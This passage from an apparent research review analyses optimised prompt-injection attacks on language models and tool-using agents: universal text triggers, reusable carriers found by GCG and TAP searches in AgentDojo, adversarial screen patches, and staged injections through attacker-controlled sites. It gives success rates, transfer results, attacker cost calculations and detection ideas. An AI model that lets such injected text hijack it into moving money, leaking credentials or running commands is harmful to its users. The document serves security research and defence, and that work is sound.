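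*DataSentinel* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, independently tests the trigger published for Llama-3-8B. It combines the trigger with seven new kinds of payload and inserts each into seven kinds of user task. The scores below show how well the model performed the attacker's task. The first column gives the model's score when asked directly to do that task, which is roughly the most an attack can achieve. The test is therefore close to a direct check of whether the trigger is universal.

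| Attacker's task | Asked directly | Neural Exec | Best hand-written attack | Payload without a carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Hate detection | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Language inference | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Spam detection | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
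| Summarisation | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

This is good evidence for retargeting, because the same 20 or so tokens brought most of the new tasks close to their ceiling with no further training. But a hand-written attack that combines several known tricks did just as well, so the trigger's advantage of at least two to one does not hold against every hand-written carrier. An attacker who already has a good one for a model like this may gain little from searching for a trigger.

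### From a loose match to an exact output

A loose match is enough for a list of paintings, but software that reads a model's output often needs an exact format. Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, used the same division into trigger and payload for a narrower purpose, which was to make the model copy the payload word for word. They trained on 5,000 examples and tested on 800, with about half the outputs in JSON, a structured format that programs can parse.

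The trigger trained for Qwen-2-7B produced exactly the right output 67.8% of the time, and the one for Llama-3.1-8B did so 54.1% of the time. The only baseline was one hand-written sentence, which worked about 12% of the time on each model. Given the *DataSentinel* result, a better hand-written attack would probably have narrowed the gap.

Copying makes it easier to build a carrier that works for any output, because the model performs the same operation every time. But it also increases w, the effort of writing a payload. The attacker has to supply the complete tool call, including the tool's name and the format of its arguments, rather than describe the goal in a sentence and leave the details to the model, as with a Neural Exec. Writing the full call may require learning how the victim's agent works.

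Liang and colleagues also found that attacks near the end of the user's text succeeded up to about ten percentage points more often than attacks near the beginning. This may help explain why the hand-written attack did so well in the *DataSentinel* test, where the injection always came at the end of the data. Pasquini and colleagues placed their injections at random points inside a passage.

### Surviving document retrieval

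An injection can work only if it reaches the model. Many applications that read long documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software cuts each document into chunks and uses an embedding model to turn every chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then passes the few chunks closest to the user's question to the language model. An injection fails if the software cuts it in two or ranks its chunk too low.

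Pasquini and colleagues made both less likely. They required the trigger to fit on a single line, because the software usually splits text at line breaks, and they favoured triggers that barely changed the embedding of the surrounding passage. In a simulated pipeline with chunks of 500 characters, the usual default, about 80% of the injections arrived intact. The hand-written triggers did worse, mostly because they contained line breaks.

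These figures measure only whether the text arrived. If arriving and working were independent, an 80% chance of arriving and a 91% chance of working would give the whole attack about a 73% chance of success. Switching to a longer payload may lower the chance of arriving, even if the trigger works as well as before. The trigger, the payload and enough ordinary text for the chunk to rank well must all fit in 500 characters.

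The team also tried one attack on a live service. They hid a harmless payload on Pasquini's web page and asked HuggingChat, a public chatbot that can search the web, who he was. The chatbot followed the payload. The same injection worked on the four other models the service offered at the time, but a test with one page and one question is weak evidence.

### Transfer to other models

In the more systematic tests, the triggers transferred poorly. The one made for OpenChat did worse than the best hand-written trigger on two of the three other open models. Triggers transferred better when the search started from a hand-written trigger instead of random tokens. A trigger made this way for OpenChat beat the hand-written ones by 170% on the other open models, but was slightly less successful on OpenChat itself.

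Triggers that start from a hand-written text also keep some of its structure, which Pasquini and colleagues thought could make them easier to detect. If so, an attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses has to choose between triggers that transfer better and triggers that a filter is less likely to recognise.

Fine-tuning offered less protection than a change of model. The team tested their Mistral-7B trigger on five popular models that other developers had derived from Mistral-7B. Its success rate varied, but it beat the best hand-written trigger on all five. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Snare* that jailbreak suffixes transfer much less between a model and its adapted version. The two results may be compatible, since a trigger can lose much of its strength and still beat a weak baseline. Even so, a company that adapts a public model should not assume that published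 triggers will stop working.

How well a copying trigger transfers to another model is hard to predict. The trigger made for Qwen-2-7B gave an exact match 49% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B, a newer model, but only 13% on Qwen-2-72B, a larger model of the same generation. The Llama-3.1-8B trigger reached 41% on the 70B version of Llama 3 and 13% on the small Llama-3.2-3B.

### How many triggers are there?

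The Neural Exec team searched for a Mistral-7B trigger twice, changing only the random seed, which also changed the starting tokens. The two resulting triggers were equally effective on average but had only 5% of their tokens in common, which is one or two tokens out of 20. This is the study's most important result for a defender who wants to block known triggers, because a dictionary-based filter that stored the first trigger would have almost nothing to match in the second.

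The paper shows these two triggers alongside two others that work equally well, one with most of its tokens after the payload and one with 40 tokens in total. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that the pool of working triggers appears to be large and diverse, and call for more research. Their examples show that blocking one trigger leaves others available, and that an attacker can find another by repeating the search.

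The four examples are much weaker evidence about the size of the pool of effective triggers. Only two of them came from the same setup. If that setup had ten effective triggers, all equally easy to find, two searches would still return different ones nine times out of ten. Two different results are therefore not enough to distinguish a pool of ten, which a defender could collect in an afternoon, from a pool of millions, which would make such a list pointless. All four examples are also for one model. To estimate the size of the pool, someone would have to run the search hundreds of times and count how often it returned a trigger close to an earlier one.

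Different tokens can also have similar effects. Many of the triggers contain fragments of computer code, especially the symbols that close a bracket or mark a comment. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these make the model treat the text before the payload as finished and the text after it as something to ignore. Every trigger for the two Mistral models also includes text resembling the marker for a user instruction, even though the search was not allowed to use the exact marker. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker partly by how the text sounds.

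The same thing happened with the image perturbations, which were nearly perpendicular to one another but looked alike. A defender can keep a far shorter list by looking for misplaced code and imitation markers than by storing trigger strings, but this would not work well for an assistant that constantly reads code.

Attackers can use the patterns too. The team used them to write a new trigger by hand, and it beat the earlier hand-written ones on all five models they tried. On GPT-4, whose weights the team did not have, it succeeded about five times as often. With the published patterns, an attacker can write a fairly good carrier without running a search, so M falls to almost nothing.

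The detector in *DataSentinel* ignores a text's wording and tests whether the text hijacks a separate language model. It gives that model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while disregarding the text. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has probably hijacked the model, and the detector raises an alarm. *DataSentinel* fine-tunes the model to be easy to hijack, using an optimised carrier that looks nothing like a Neural Exec.

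For each of the seven attacker tasks, the detector missed at most 1% of the Neural Exec attacks on average, and its false alarm rate was also at most 1%. It did equally well on triggers made for four other models. An ordinary classifier trained on examples of one hand-written attack missed 20% to 55%, depending on the attacker's task. So triggers that share almost no tokens can still be easy to detect by their effect. The evaluation was static, though, because none of these triggers had been optimised to evade the detector.

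### Newer models

The 91% figure is for models from 2023 and early 2024. A more recent result comes from RSAC, the security conference company where Pasquini later worked. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attack on the small language model that Apple builds into its phones and computers. The researchers combined a Neural Exec with a separate method for getting past Apple's content filters, and succeeded on 76 of 100 random prompts. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened the affected systems in updates in March 2026. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, also from RSAC, reports that the researchers had seen no sign of criminals using the attack.

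The 76% and 91% figures can't be compared directly because the two tests measured different things. On Apple's model, an attempt counted as a success only if both the trigger and the filter bypass worked, so the trigger must have worked at least 76% of the time. The payloads were also less varied, since each one told the model to output a particular offensive text. That is closer to the copying task of Liang and colleagues than to the mixed instructions in the original study. RSAC says an attacker can change the payload without recomputing the trigger, but the test covered only this one type of request.

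By definition, a universal trigger is only guaranteed to make the model do what it would do for an ordinary user. Apple's filters would have blocked these outputs no matter who asked for them, which is another reason the attack needed a second method.

This kind of trigger is harder to measure on the strongest commercial models because the search needs gradients, which require access to weights that developers keep private. Outsiders can try triggers made on other models, as Hofer and colleagues did with little success on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this only tests whether those triggers transfer. Only Anthropic could use this kind of search to find out how well a trigger optimised on Claude itself would work. However, Pasquini and colleagues expected that search methods using only a model's outputs could replace the gradients.

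Hand-written carriers also seem to be getting weaker. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), the best of six standard templates made an agent running on GPT-4o-mini carry out the attacker's goal 22.9% of the time, and the templates generally did worse on newer models. A good hand-written attack made the search for a trigger unnecessary on Llama-3-8B, but an attacker has more to gain from searching when a model has learned to resist the familiar templates.

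## Reusable prefixes and suffixes against tool-using agents

The Neural Exec experiments did not show how much harder it is to find a reusable carrier (effort M) than a fixed attack (effort F). Hofer and colleagues reported run times and success rates that allow this comparison. They attacked agents that send emails and transfer money in a simulation. On the same models, they searched both for attacks on one known situation and for carriers that had to work in many.

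### How AgentDojo checks an attack

The tests ran in AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. Each environment contains data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, that the agent can read or change only by calling tools. Some entries, such as the body of an email, contain placeholders for the attacker's text.

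AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 goals, which made 629 pairs. For each goal, a short program checks the state after the agent finishes, for example to see whether money went to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

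Success depends heavily on the setting and the goal. Early attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in Slack, perhaps because the attacker controls much of what the tools return there. Attacks never achieved one Travel goal, which required the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal data. The agent often did only one of the two.

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four goals from each of four settings, for a total of 80 pairs. To search for reusable carriers, they used three user tasks and two goals from each of Workspace, Banking and Slack, or 18 pairs. They left Travel out of the search to test whether a carrier works in an unfamiliar setting.

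### Two ways to search

One search used GCG, the token-swapping method behind the jailbreak suffixes, with 15 tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it. In a trial on Workspace tasks, this arrangement succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when all 30 tokens came before the goal and 3% when all came after.

The GCG search rewarded a plain sentence in which the agent says it will carry out the goal, rather than the tool call itself. In a small comparison, this worked about 13% of the time, versus about 5% for rewarding the exact call. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the agent's context already contains the tool descriptions and other details, so the injected text only has to steer the model towards using them. If so, a one-sentence goal is enough, unlike with Liang and colleagues' copying triggers, and w stays low.

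The other search was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues designed for jailbreaks in *Tree of Attacks* (2023). One language model writes several variants of an attack, and a second discards those that look unlikely to work. The target model answers the rest, the second model scores the answers, and the best variants become the starting point for the next round. TAP needs only the target's replies, so it works on models whose weights are private. When Mehrotra and colleagues allowed only one variant per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

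In the agent version, GPT-5 wrote the attacks and GPT-5-mini scored them from 1 to 10. To attack a single pair, GPT-5 could see the conversation and wrote the whole injection, with the goal worked into it. To make a reusable carrier, it wrote a prefix and suffix to go around any goal, and received the average result over the 18 training pairs as feedback.

### Reusable carriers matched single-task attacks

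The table shows attack success rates over the 80 pairs. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times and tried each resulting attack six times.

| Target model | Search | Attack made for one pair | Reusable carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 | TAP | 4.5% | 4.7% |

*Learning to Inject* reports that stating the goal with no carrier worked 11.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, so both searches raised the success rate a lot. Qwen3-4B is a small open model, though, and GPT-5 was far harder to attack.

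Surprisingly, the reusable carriers did as well as the single-task attacks. With unlimited time, a search for a single-task attack should never do worse, because it could in principle find the reusable carrier with that task's goal inside it. The equal scores therefore reflect limits of the search. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimising over varied tasks stops a search from getting stuck on a mediocre solution. Zou and colleagues' suffixes for the Llama model also did better when trained on many requests.

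Noisy scores may be another reason. When GPT-5-mini predicted that an attack would succeed, it was right only 52% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 29% for GPT-5. Averaging over 18 pairs probably smooths out some of these errors, while the search for a single-task attack relies on one pair. AgentDojo's own checks produced the final success rates, so the judge's mistakes weakened the attacks but did not inflate the results. A better judge would probably raise the success rates in both columns.

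On GPT-5, the two kinds of attack had similar average success rates, but the reusable carriers broke 30% of the pairs at least once, compared with about 14% for the single-task attacks. Hofer and colleagues describe this as success within four attempts. Each attempt is a separate search, so the 30% combines results from four different carriers. It must also include repeated trials of each carrier, because one trial of each, at an average success rate of 4.7%, could break at most 19% of pairs.

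The reusable carriers succeeded about 16% of the time on the pairs they could break, and the single-task attacks about 32% on theirs. These figures are each type's average success rate divided by the share of pairs it broke. A criminal who sends the same message to thousands of inboxes would prefer the reusable carriers for their wider reach, while someone with one chance at a particular victim might prefer the tailored attack.

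### When a reusable carrier pays off

A TAP search took about 0.6 hours for a single-task attack and 2.4 hours for a reusable carrier. With GCG, the times were 1.5 and 21.9 hours. If writing a payload takes no time, the earlier break-even formula, M/(F − w), gives

$$\frac{2.4}{0.6}=4 \quad\text{targets for TAP, and}\quad \frac{21.9}{1.5}\approx 15 \quad\text{for GCG.}$$

A target here is one user task combined with one attacker goal, so an attacker with a single goal has 15 targets if users might ask the agent to do 15 different tasks.

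This calculation assumes that a reusable carrier succeeds as often as a single-task attack. If the success rates are p_M for the carrier and p_F for the single-task attack, the break-even number becomes (M/F) × (p_F/p_M). This correction is small for the results above, but it matters when a weaker model writes the attacks. Hofer and colleagues repeated the TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini as the attacking model. The table assumes that those searches took as long as the ones with GPT-5.

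| Search and attacking model | Target model | Single-task success | Reusable success | Break-even targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% | 14 |
| TAP, GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4 |
| TAP, GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4 |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% | 14 |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 28 |

Elapsed time also understates the work needed to find a TAP carrier. The team tested each candidate carrier on the 18 training pairs in parallel, which shortened the search without reducing the number of queries. If the two kinds of search tried the same number of candidates, the break-even point would be 18 targets when measured in queries, instead of four when measured in elapsed time. The query figure matters more to an attacker who pays for each query, or who might attract attention by making thousands of them.

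Even with a reusable carrier, fitting the payload to each goal may take some effort. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined ready-made disguises with repeated rewriting for each goal. In one test on Qwen3.5-27B, the disguises alone led to a harmful action in 24% of cases and rewriting alone in 18%. Together they reached 67%, after an average of two or three rounds.

An attacker can also reuse the model that writes the attacks. *PISmith* (2026) trains such a model by reinforcement learning, using the success or failure of its own attempts. Against a Llama-based model trained to resist injections, the training took 15,000 queries, and attacking 13 benchmarks then took another 17,000. TAP needed no training but used 82,110 queries on the same benchmarks. That is about 6,300 queries per benchmark for TAP and 1,300 for the trained attacker. After about three benchmarks, the trained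 attacker would therefore have used fewer queries in total, including training, if the benchmarks are similar in size and the two methods succeed about equally often. Blocking one attack string would do little, since the trained model can write another.

The comparison of effort also assumes that the attacker can choose between a single-task attack and a reusable one. A single-task attack requires knowing what the user will ask and what the agent's environment contains, such as file names and addresses. Someone who emails a stranger usually knows neither, so they need a carrier that works across user tasks.

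Defenders have to block a carrier before the attacker reaches the break-even point. If they recognise and block a TAP carrier after its third use, the attacker would have done better with three separate attacks. But if blocking it takes them a month, the attacker may already have used it on thousands of people, and can find a replacement with another 2.4 hours of searching.

### Unfamiliar settings

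On Qwen3-4B, the TAP carriers' success rate fell only slightly when they were moved to Travel. Their success rate in Travel averaged about 21% across the two target models and was 0% on GPT-5, so it must have been roughly 42% on Qwen3-4B. The GCG carriers' rate fell more, perhaps because they were fitted too closely to details of the training contexts.

On GPT-5, the TAP carriers worked at least as well on new combinations from the three training settings as on the pairs they had trained on, but all 480 attempts in Travel failed (four carriers, 20 pairs and six trials of each). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a 4.7% success rate would have produced about 23 successes. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the carriers had overfitted to the training settings. Some of the Travel goals may also be inherently harder, since a bare instruction almost never worked there on Qwen3-4B.

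These results don't fully separate transfer to new attacker goals from transfer to new user tasks, because Hofer and colleagues grouped pairs where only the goal was new with pairs where only the user task was new. Keeping the user task fixed and changing only the goal would test retargeting more cleanly.

The kind of text that works on each model may explain part of the difference. On Qwen3-4B, many successful injections claimed some authority and told the agent to abandon its task. Such text isn't specific to hotels or bank transfers, so an attacker can reuse it with almost any goal. GPT-5 mostly ignored these claims. The attacks that worked on it fit the user's task. For example, some posed as payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to pay, and others presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete first.

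An attack of that second kind is harder to retarget, because payment details belong on a bill but an instruction to delete a calendar entry would look out of place there. If newer models keep getting better at ignoring claims of authority, attackers may have to give up some modularity to succeed. Presenting the action as a step to complete first is more flexible, since an attacker can substitute different actions, but the step still has to make sense in context.

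GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, even when the injection included instructions not to. These attacks usually went no further, because a planted message cannot answer questions. *Learning to Inject* reports similar behaviour from Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Other models

To test transfer, Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs on which the attacks had already had some success, so success rates on Qwen3-4B are higher than in the main experiment.

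| Model receiving the attack | Attack made for one pair | Reusable carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Reusable carriers transferred better to a related model, Qwen3-32B, where they kept about 76% of their original success rate while the single-task attacks kept 40%. Training on varied tasks may have removed some of the details that work only on one model. But this advantage did not help against GPT-5 or Claude, and even the 7.7% on Gemini is low.

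All of these transfers used GCG's strings of odd tokens and came from one small model. *Learning to Inject* suggests that how well an attack transfers depends on its type and the source model. It trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, with at most 260 queries each, then tested them on eight task pairs from all four AgentDojo settings. They succeeded 48% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 10% on GPT-5-nano itself. One recurring pattern worked on up to 70 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

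Eight pairs is a small sample, and the choice of goal seems to matter a lot. When the same study kept one banking goal fixed and varied the user's task, success on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.7%. The wider transfer also disrupted the agents' normal work. GPT-4o-mini completed 75% of the user tasks without an attack and 37.5% with one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50% to 7%. With the fixed goal, most models completed user tasks about as often as usual. Users are more likely to notice an attack when the agent also fails to do what they asked, so a widely reusable suffix may be discovered sooner.

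### The attacking model's ability

Switching the attacking model from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 improved TAP's single-task attacks only moderately, but it raised the success rate of reusable carriers on Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%. If the team had used only GPT-5-mini, they would have concluded that reusable carriers work much worse than single-task attacks.

GPT-5's advantage over GPT-5-mini may come partly from greater willingness to write attacks, not only from greater ability. In an early version of the experiment, 37% of GPT-5-mini's final injections were empty and another 10% contained a refusal. Some included a warning that the text was a prompt injection and that the target should not trust what followed. Changes to the set-up halved these problems, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini.

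A low success rate for reusable carriers may reflect the attacking model's weakness more than the target's robustness. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so an attacker today could use a better model to write the carriers. The targets have improved too, and we can't tell from these experiments whether attackers or targets have improved more.

### Why one carrier might work across tasks

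A carrier can work with a new goal only if the model handles the old and new goals similarly. To find what successful injections have in common, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen3.5-27B gave to the injected text just before it replied. They used 90 AgentDojo attacks, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed.

Successful injections received more attention than failed ones, mainly in layers 31 to 47 of the model's 64. The model's uncertainty about the next token was low when an attack clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and much higher in partial cases. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the injected text competes with the rest of the context for attention, and that the model switches from ignoring the instruction to following it once that attention passes a threshold. Their search also tended to increase attention in these layers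 as it refined an attack, although it had access only to the agent's behaviour.

They then changed the attention directly:

- Blocking attention to the injected text in layers 31 to 47 stopped 9 of the 28 successful attacks. Blocking it in earlier layers stopped 4, and in later layers 3.
- Strongly increasing attention in layers 31 to 47 made 15 of the 32 failed attacks succeed.
- Increasing it step by step in the 30 partial cases, by 1, 2, 5 and 10 units, produced 1, 2, 7 and 12 successes.

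The second result is good evidence that attention can cause an attack to succeed. The evidence that these particular layers are decisive is weaker, because 19 of the 28 attacks still worked with attention blocked there, and the difference of five cases from the earlier layers could be chance. The partial cases don't show a sharp threshold, since successes rose roughly in proportion to the added attention. But each case could still have its own threshold at a different level, which would produce the same gradual rise.

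If attention does decide the outcome, that would help explain why carriers can be reused. A carrier would only have to draw enough attention to the injected text, and the goal inside could be almost anything the agent can do. But Chen and colleagues measured the carrier and goal together and did not test different goals in the same carrier. The closest evidence comes from jailbreaks, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a suffix's dominance of attention on a single random request gave some indication of how many other requests it would work on. The suffix's influence therefore seems to depend largely on the suffix itself.

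A later study complicates the idea of one shared mechanism. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) paired hijacked AgentDojo runs in Slack with runs that had resisted the attack, then swapped the model's internal state between them just before its next action. After the swap, the attack succeeded in 65% of the runs that had resisted it and in 15% of the hijacked runs. Chen and colleagues had tried a similar swap between the first and last versions of an attack, and it changed the outcome in only one or two of 28 cases. They concluded that attention mattered and the internal state did not. But most successful attacks on their model had worked without any refinement, so many of the pairs may have contained two successful versions, and swapping those would show little.

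Yu and colleagues also looked for directions in the model's internal state that separate hijacked runs from resisted ones, and found that shifting the state along these directions could reduce attack success. A direction estimated from one source of outside text, such as Slack messages, usually worked poorly on another, such as the agent's stored memory. If successful injections all relied on one mechanism, we would expect the same correction to work on both sources. A carrier may likewise depend on how a model handles a particular kind of text. That would fit the failure of the GPT-5 carriers in Travel, although Yu and colleagues studied much smaller models.

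## Image patches and page triggers that carry one fixed instruction

Aichberger and colleagues optimised each of their screen patches for a single harmful program. The patches therefore have no slot for a goal the attacker writes, unlike Hofer and colleagues' reusable prefixes and suffixes.

### A whole program in one patch

The agent in these experiments controls a Windows desktop in a public test environment, Windows Agent Arena. At each step it takes a screenshot, and a screen parser draws numbered boxes around the icons and text it finds and lists them in words. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives all this with the user's request and writes a short program, which the computer runs.

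The attacker controls about a seventh of the screen, for example the middle of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. The search changes each pixel value in that area by at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the picture still looks ordinary. It continues until the model gives every token of the attacker's program a probability above 99%. The search requires the model's weights, so the experiments used open models from the Llama 3.2 Vision series.

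They tried two programs, one that overloads the computer's memory (33 tokens) and one that opens a pornographic website (52 tokens). An attempt succeeded only if the model's output matched the program exactly.

Aichberger and colleagues put the whole program in the patch because attacks that only steered the agent and left it to write the harmful code often failed at the writing stage. This makes the attack more reliable but rules out retargeting, because the search optimizes for only one exact output.

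### What the patch can tolerate

The first patches were each optimised on a single prompt and screenshot. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, they also worked on 57–100% of new prompts. They never worked on new screenshots, even when only the desktop icons had moved.

The team then trained patches on every combination of 12 prompts and 12 screenshots. The table shows the range of success rates across these patches. Temperature 1 adds randomness to the model's choice of tokens.

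| Test condition | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same, with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screens, met partway through a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The last row is probably the closest to real use, because an agent usually has to open a browser and find a site before it sees anyone's post.

Patches transferred much less well across models. One patch, optimised on three models at once, worked on all three with new prompts and screens. It never worked on a fourth, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, even though it is the base version of one of the three.

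Patches that work more widely also take more computation to make. A desktop patch for one screen took about 600 optimisation steps, the universal version 20,000, and the three-model version 74,000. Each step for the universal patch processed eight prompt-and-screen pairs, so it probably took more than 250 times as much computation as the single-screen patch. None of this extra work carries over to a new goal, so an attacker who wants ten programs has to run the 20,000-step search ten times.

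### Fixed triggers in a page's text

Text attacks can have the same limit. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked an agent that runs on Llama-3.1-8B and reads web pages as structured text. They used GCG to find strings that an attacker could hide in any part of a page they control. Each string triggers one preset action, such as clicking a banner ad, whatever the user has asked for.

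For each of five real websites, Johnson and colleagues trained a trigger on 25 user requests and tested it on 200. The lowest success rate was 83%. Many failures came from requests with one obvious correct action, such as clicking a particular logo. They suggest that the model already assigned the correct action such a high probability that the trigger could not override it.

Triggers transferred less well across pages. One trigger, trained on eight login pages, made the agent send the user's login details to an outsider. On 11 new login pages, the agent leaked both the username and the password three times, and at least one of them six times. The single-site triggers did not work on a Llama-2 model or a Mistral model.

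A trigger designed to cause one preset click may stop working even on the same site. The agent refers to each page element by a number, and the trigger contains the advertisement's number. If the site adds a menu, that number may refer to a different element.

### Images that leave the request open

An image can also carry a retargetable attack. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Henderson and colleagues optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4, an early open chat model, more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They used no user requests during the optimisation, then paired the image with 40 harmful requests and checked ten answers to each by hand. The table shows how often the model complied.

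| Type of request | Ordinary image | Optimised, small pixel changes | Optimised, no limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The 66 sentences expressed hatred of particular groups and of humanity, so the requests for disinformation and for help with crime were new kinds of payload. The model already complied with about half of those requests when given an ordinary image, so the attack accounted for only part of the final compliance rates.

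Qi and colleagues compare their method to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights. The image makes the model generally more willing to produce harmful text, and the typed request determines what the model writes.

*Attention Hijacking* shows that one method can produce both fixed and retargetable images. It adds a term to the objective that makes the model attend more to the image and less to the user's question while generating a reply. Images optimized for one exact reply produced it for 66–96% of unrelated questions on three models, compared with 0.1–24% for earlier methods. When the target was only a reply that began by agreeing to a harmful request, the images succeeded on 94% of harmful requests that were not used to make them.

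A search that targets an exact reply fixes the whole output in advance, while one that targets only an agreeable opening lets the request determine the rest of the answer.

A retargetable image would be harder to use against an agent, because someone still has to supply the payload. In a jailbreak, the attacker types it, but an attacker who controls only a picture on someone else's screen would have to put it in readable text nearby, where a person or a text filter might notice it.

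### Changing the goal without changing the patch

An attacker can get around the limits of a fixed instruction by using it to make the agent load content that the attacker can change. One of Aichberger and colleagues' image patches makes the agent open a particular web address. If the attacker owns that site, they can put further instructions on its pages and rewrite them at any time. Greshake and colleagues described the same kind of staged injection for text.

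*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares this stage to command and control in ordinary malware, where an infected computer contacts the attacker's server for instructions. The payload is whatever the site contains when the agent visits, so the attacker need not choose it when planting the injection.

The attacker's total effort is then M + nw, as for any modular attack, where M covers the search for the patch and a carrier for the site's text. Aichberger and colleagues proposed this extension but did not test it. The second stage is an ordinary prompt injection, which the agent may ignore. Hofer and colleagues' reusable carriers worked about 5% of the time on GPT-5. If the site's instructions work equally often and the patch works 90% of the time, the whole attack works less than 5% of the time. However, the attacker controls a whole page instead of a seventh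 of the screen, and could fill it with more patches and text.

Suppose a social network inspects every picture its users upload. Even if its staff recognise a patch and test it on the right model in an isolated machine, they learn only which address it makes the model open. The attacker can keep the site at that address harmless until the inspection is over, then add instructions to steal files. Inspecting the picture again would reveal nothing new, because only the site has changed.

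Checking the site has a similar weakness, because its content can change between the check and the agent's use of it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied this problem in agents, and its automated methods detected it with at most 25% accuracy. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site can also recognise AI agents and show them a different page from the one a human inspector sees.

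The address itself stays fixed, though, so a defender can block it. This stops every goal the attacker might put on the site, and the attacker needs a new search to encode another address. Blocking is harder if the address belongs to a large service with many legitimate users.

Defenders can also check the agent's actions. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate verifier that receives the user's request and the agent's next action but not the screenshot, so the patch cannot influence it. For example, the verifier could flag an attempt to open an unknown website when the user asked to set a timer.

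### Producing a command and carrying it out

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the program the attacker wanted. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, also checked what happened to the computer afterwards. They placed patches on web pages to make an agent run a terminal command, such as one that copies the user's private key or deletes a folder. They tested all 120 combinations of 15 attack goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks on each of five small open models, using patches optimised on the model being tested.

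They measured whether the model produced the command text, whether the agent's software accepted the output as the intended action, and whether the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

| Model | Command text produced | Action accepted | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
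| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The patch controlled the model's words 84.5% of the time but caused the intended harm only 20.3% of the time. It controlled UI-TARS's words more often than any other model's, yet none of the attacks on UI-TARS achieved their goal.

Some of the loss comes from the change in test conditions. The first measure appears to come from stored screenshots and the other two from live runs, where the browser's rendering, cropping and compression altered the patch. Much of the rest comes from the agents' mistakes. Aguvis often wrote explanations or malformed commands, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places. Other runs failed because the agent typed into the wrong window or took steps in the wrong order.

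Most of these failures are not defences. An agent that clicks in the wrong place will also fail at its user's tasks, and fixing that fault could make the attack work better. The user therefore can't rely on the gap between 84.5% and 20.3% as a safety margin.

The 20.3% is also specific to this set-up. All four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made the attacks easier. But the patches had to appear exactly where the team had trained them. In a separate test of command text, one patch succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. An attacker who can't control where the picture appears would probably do much worse.

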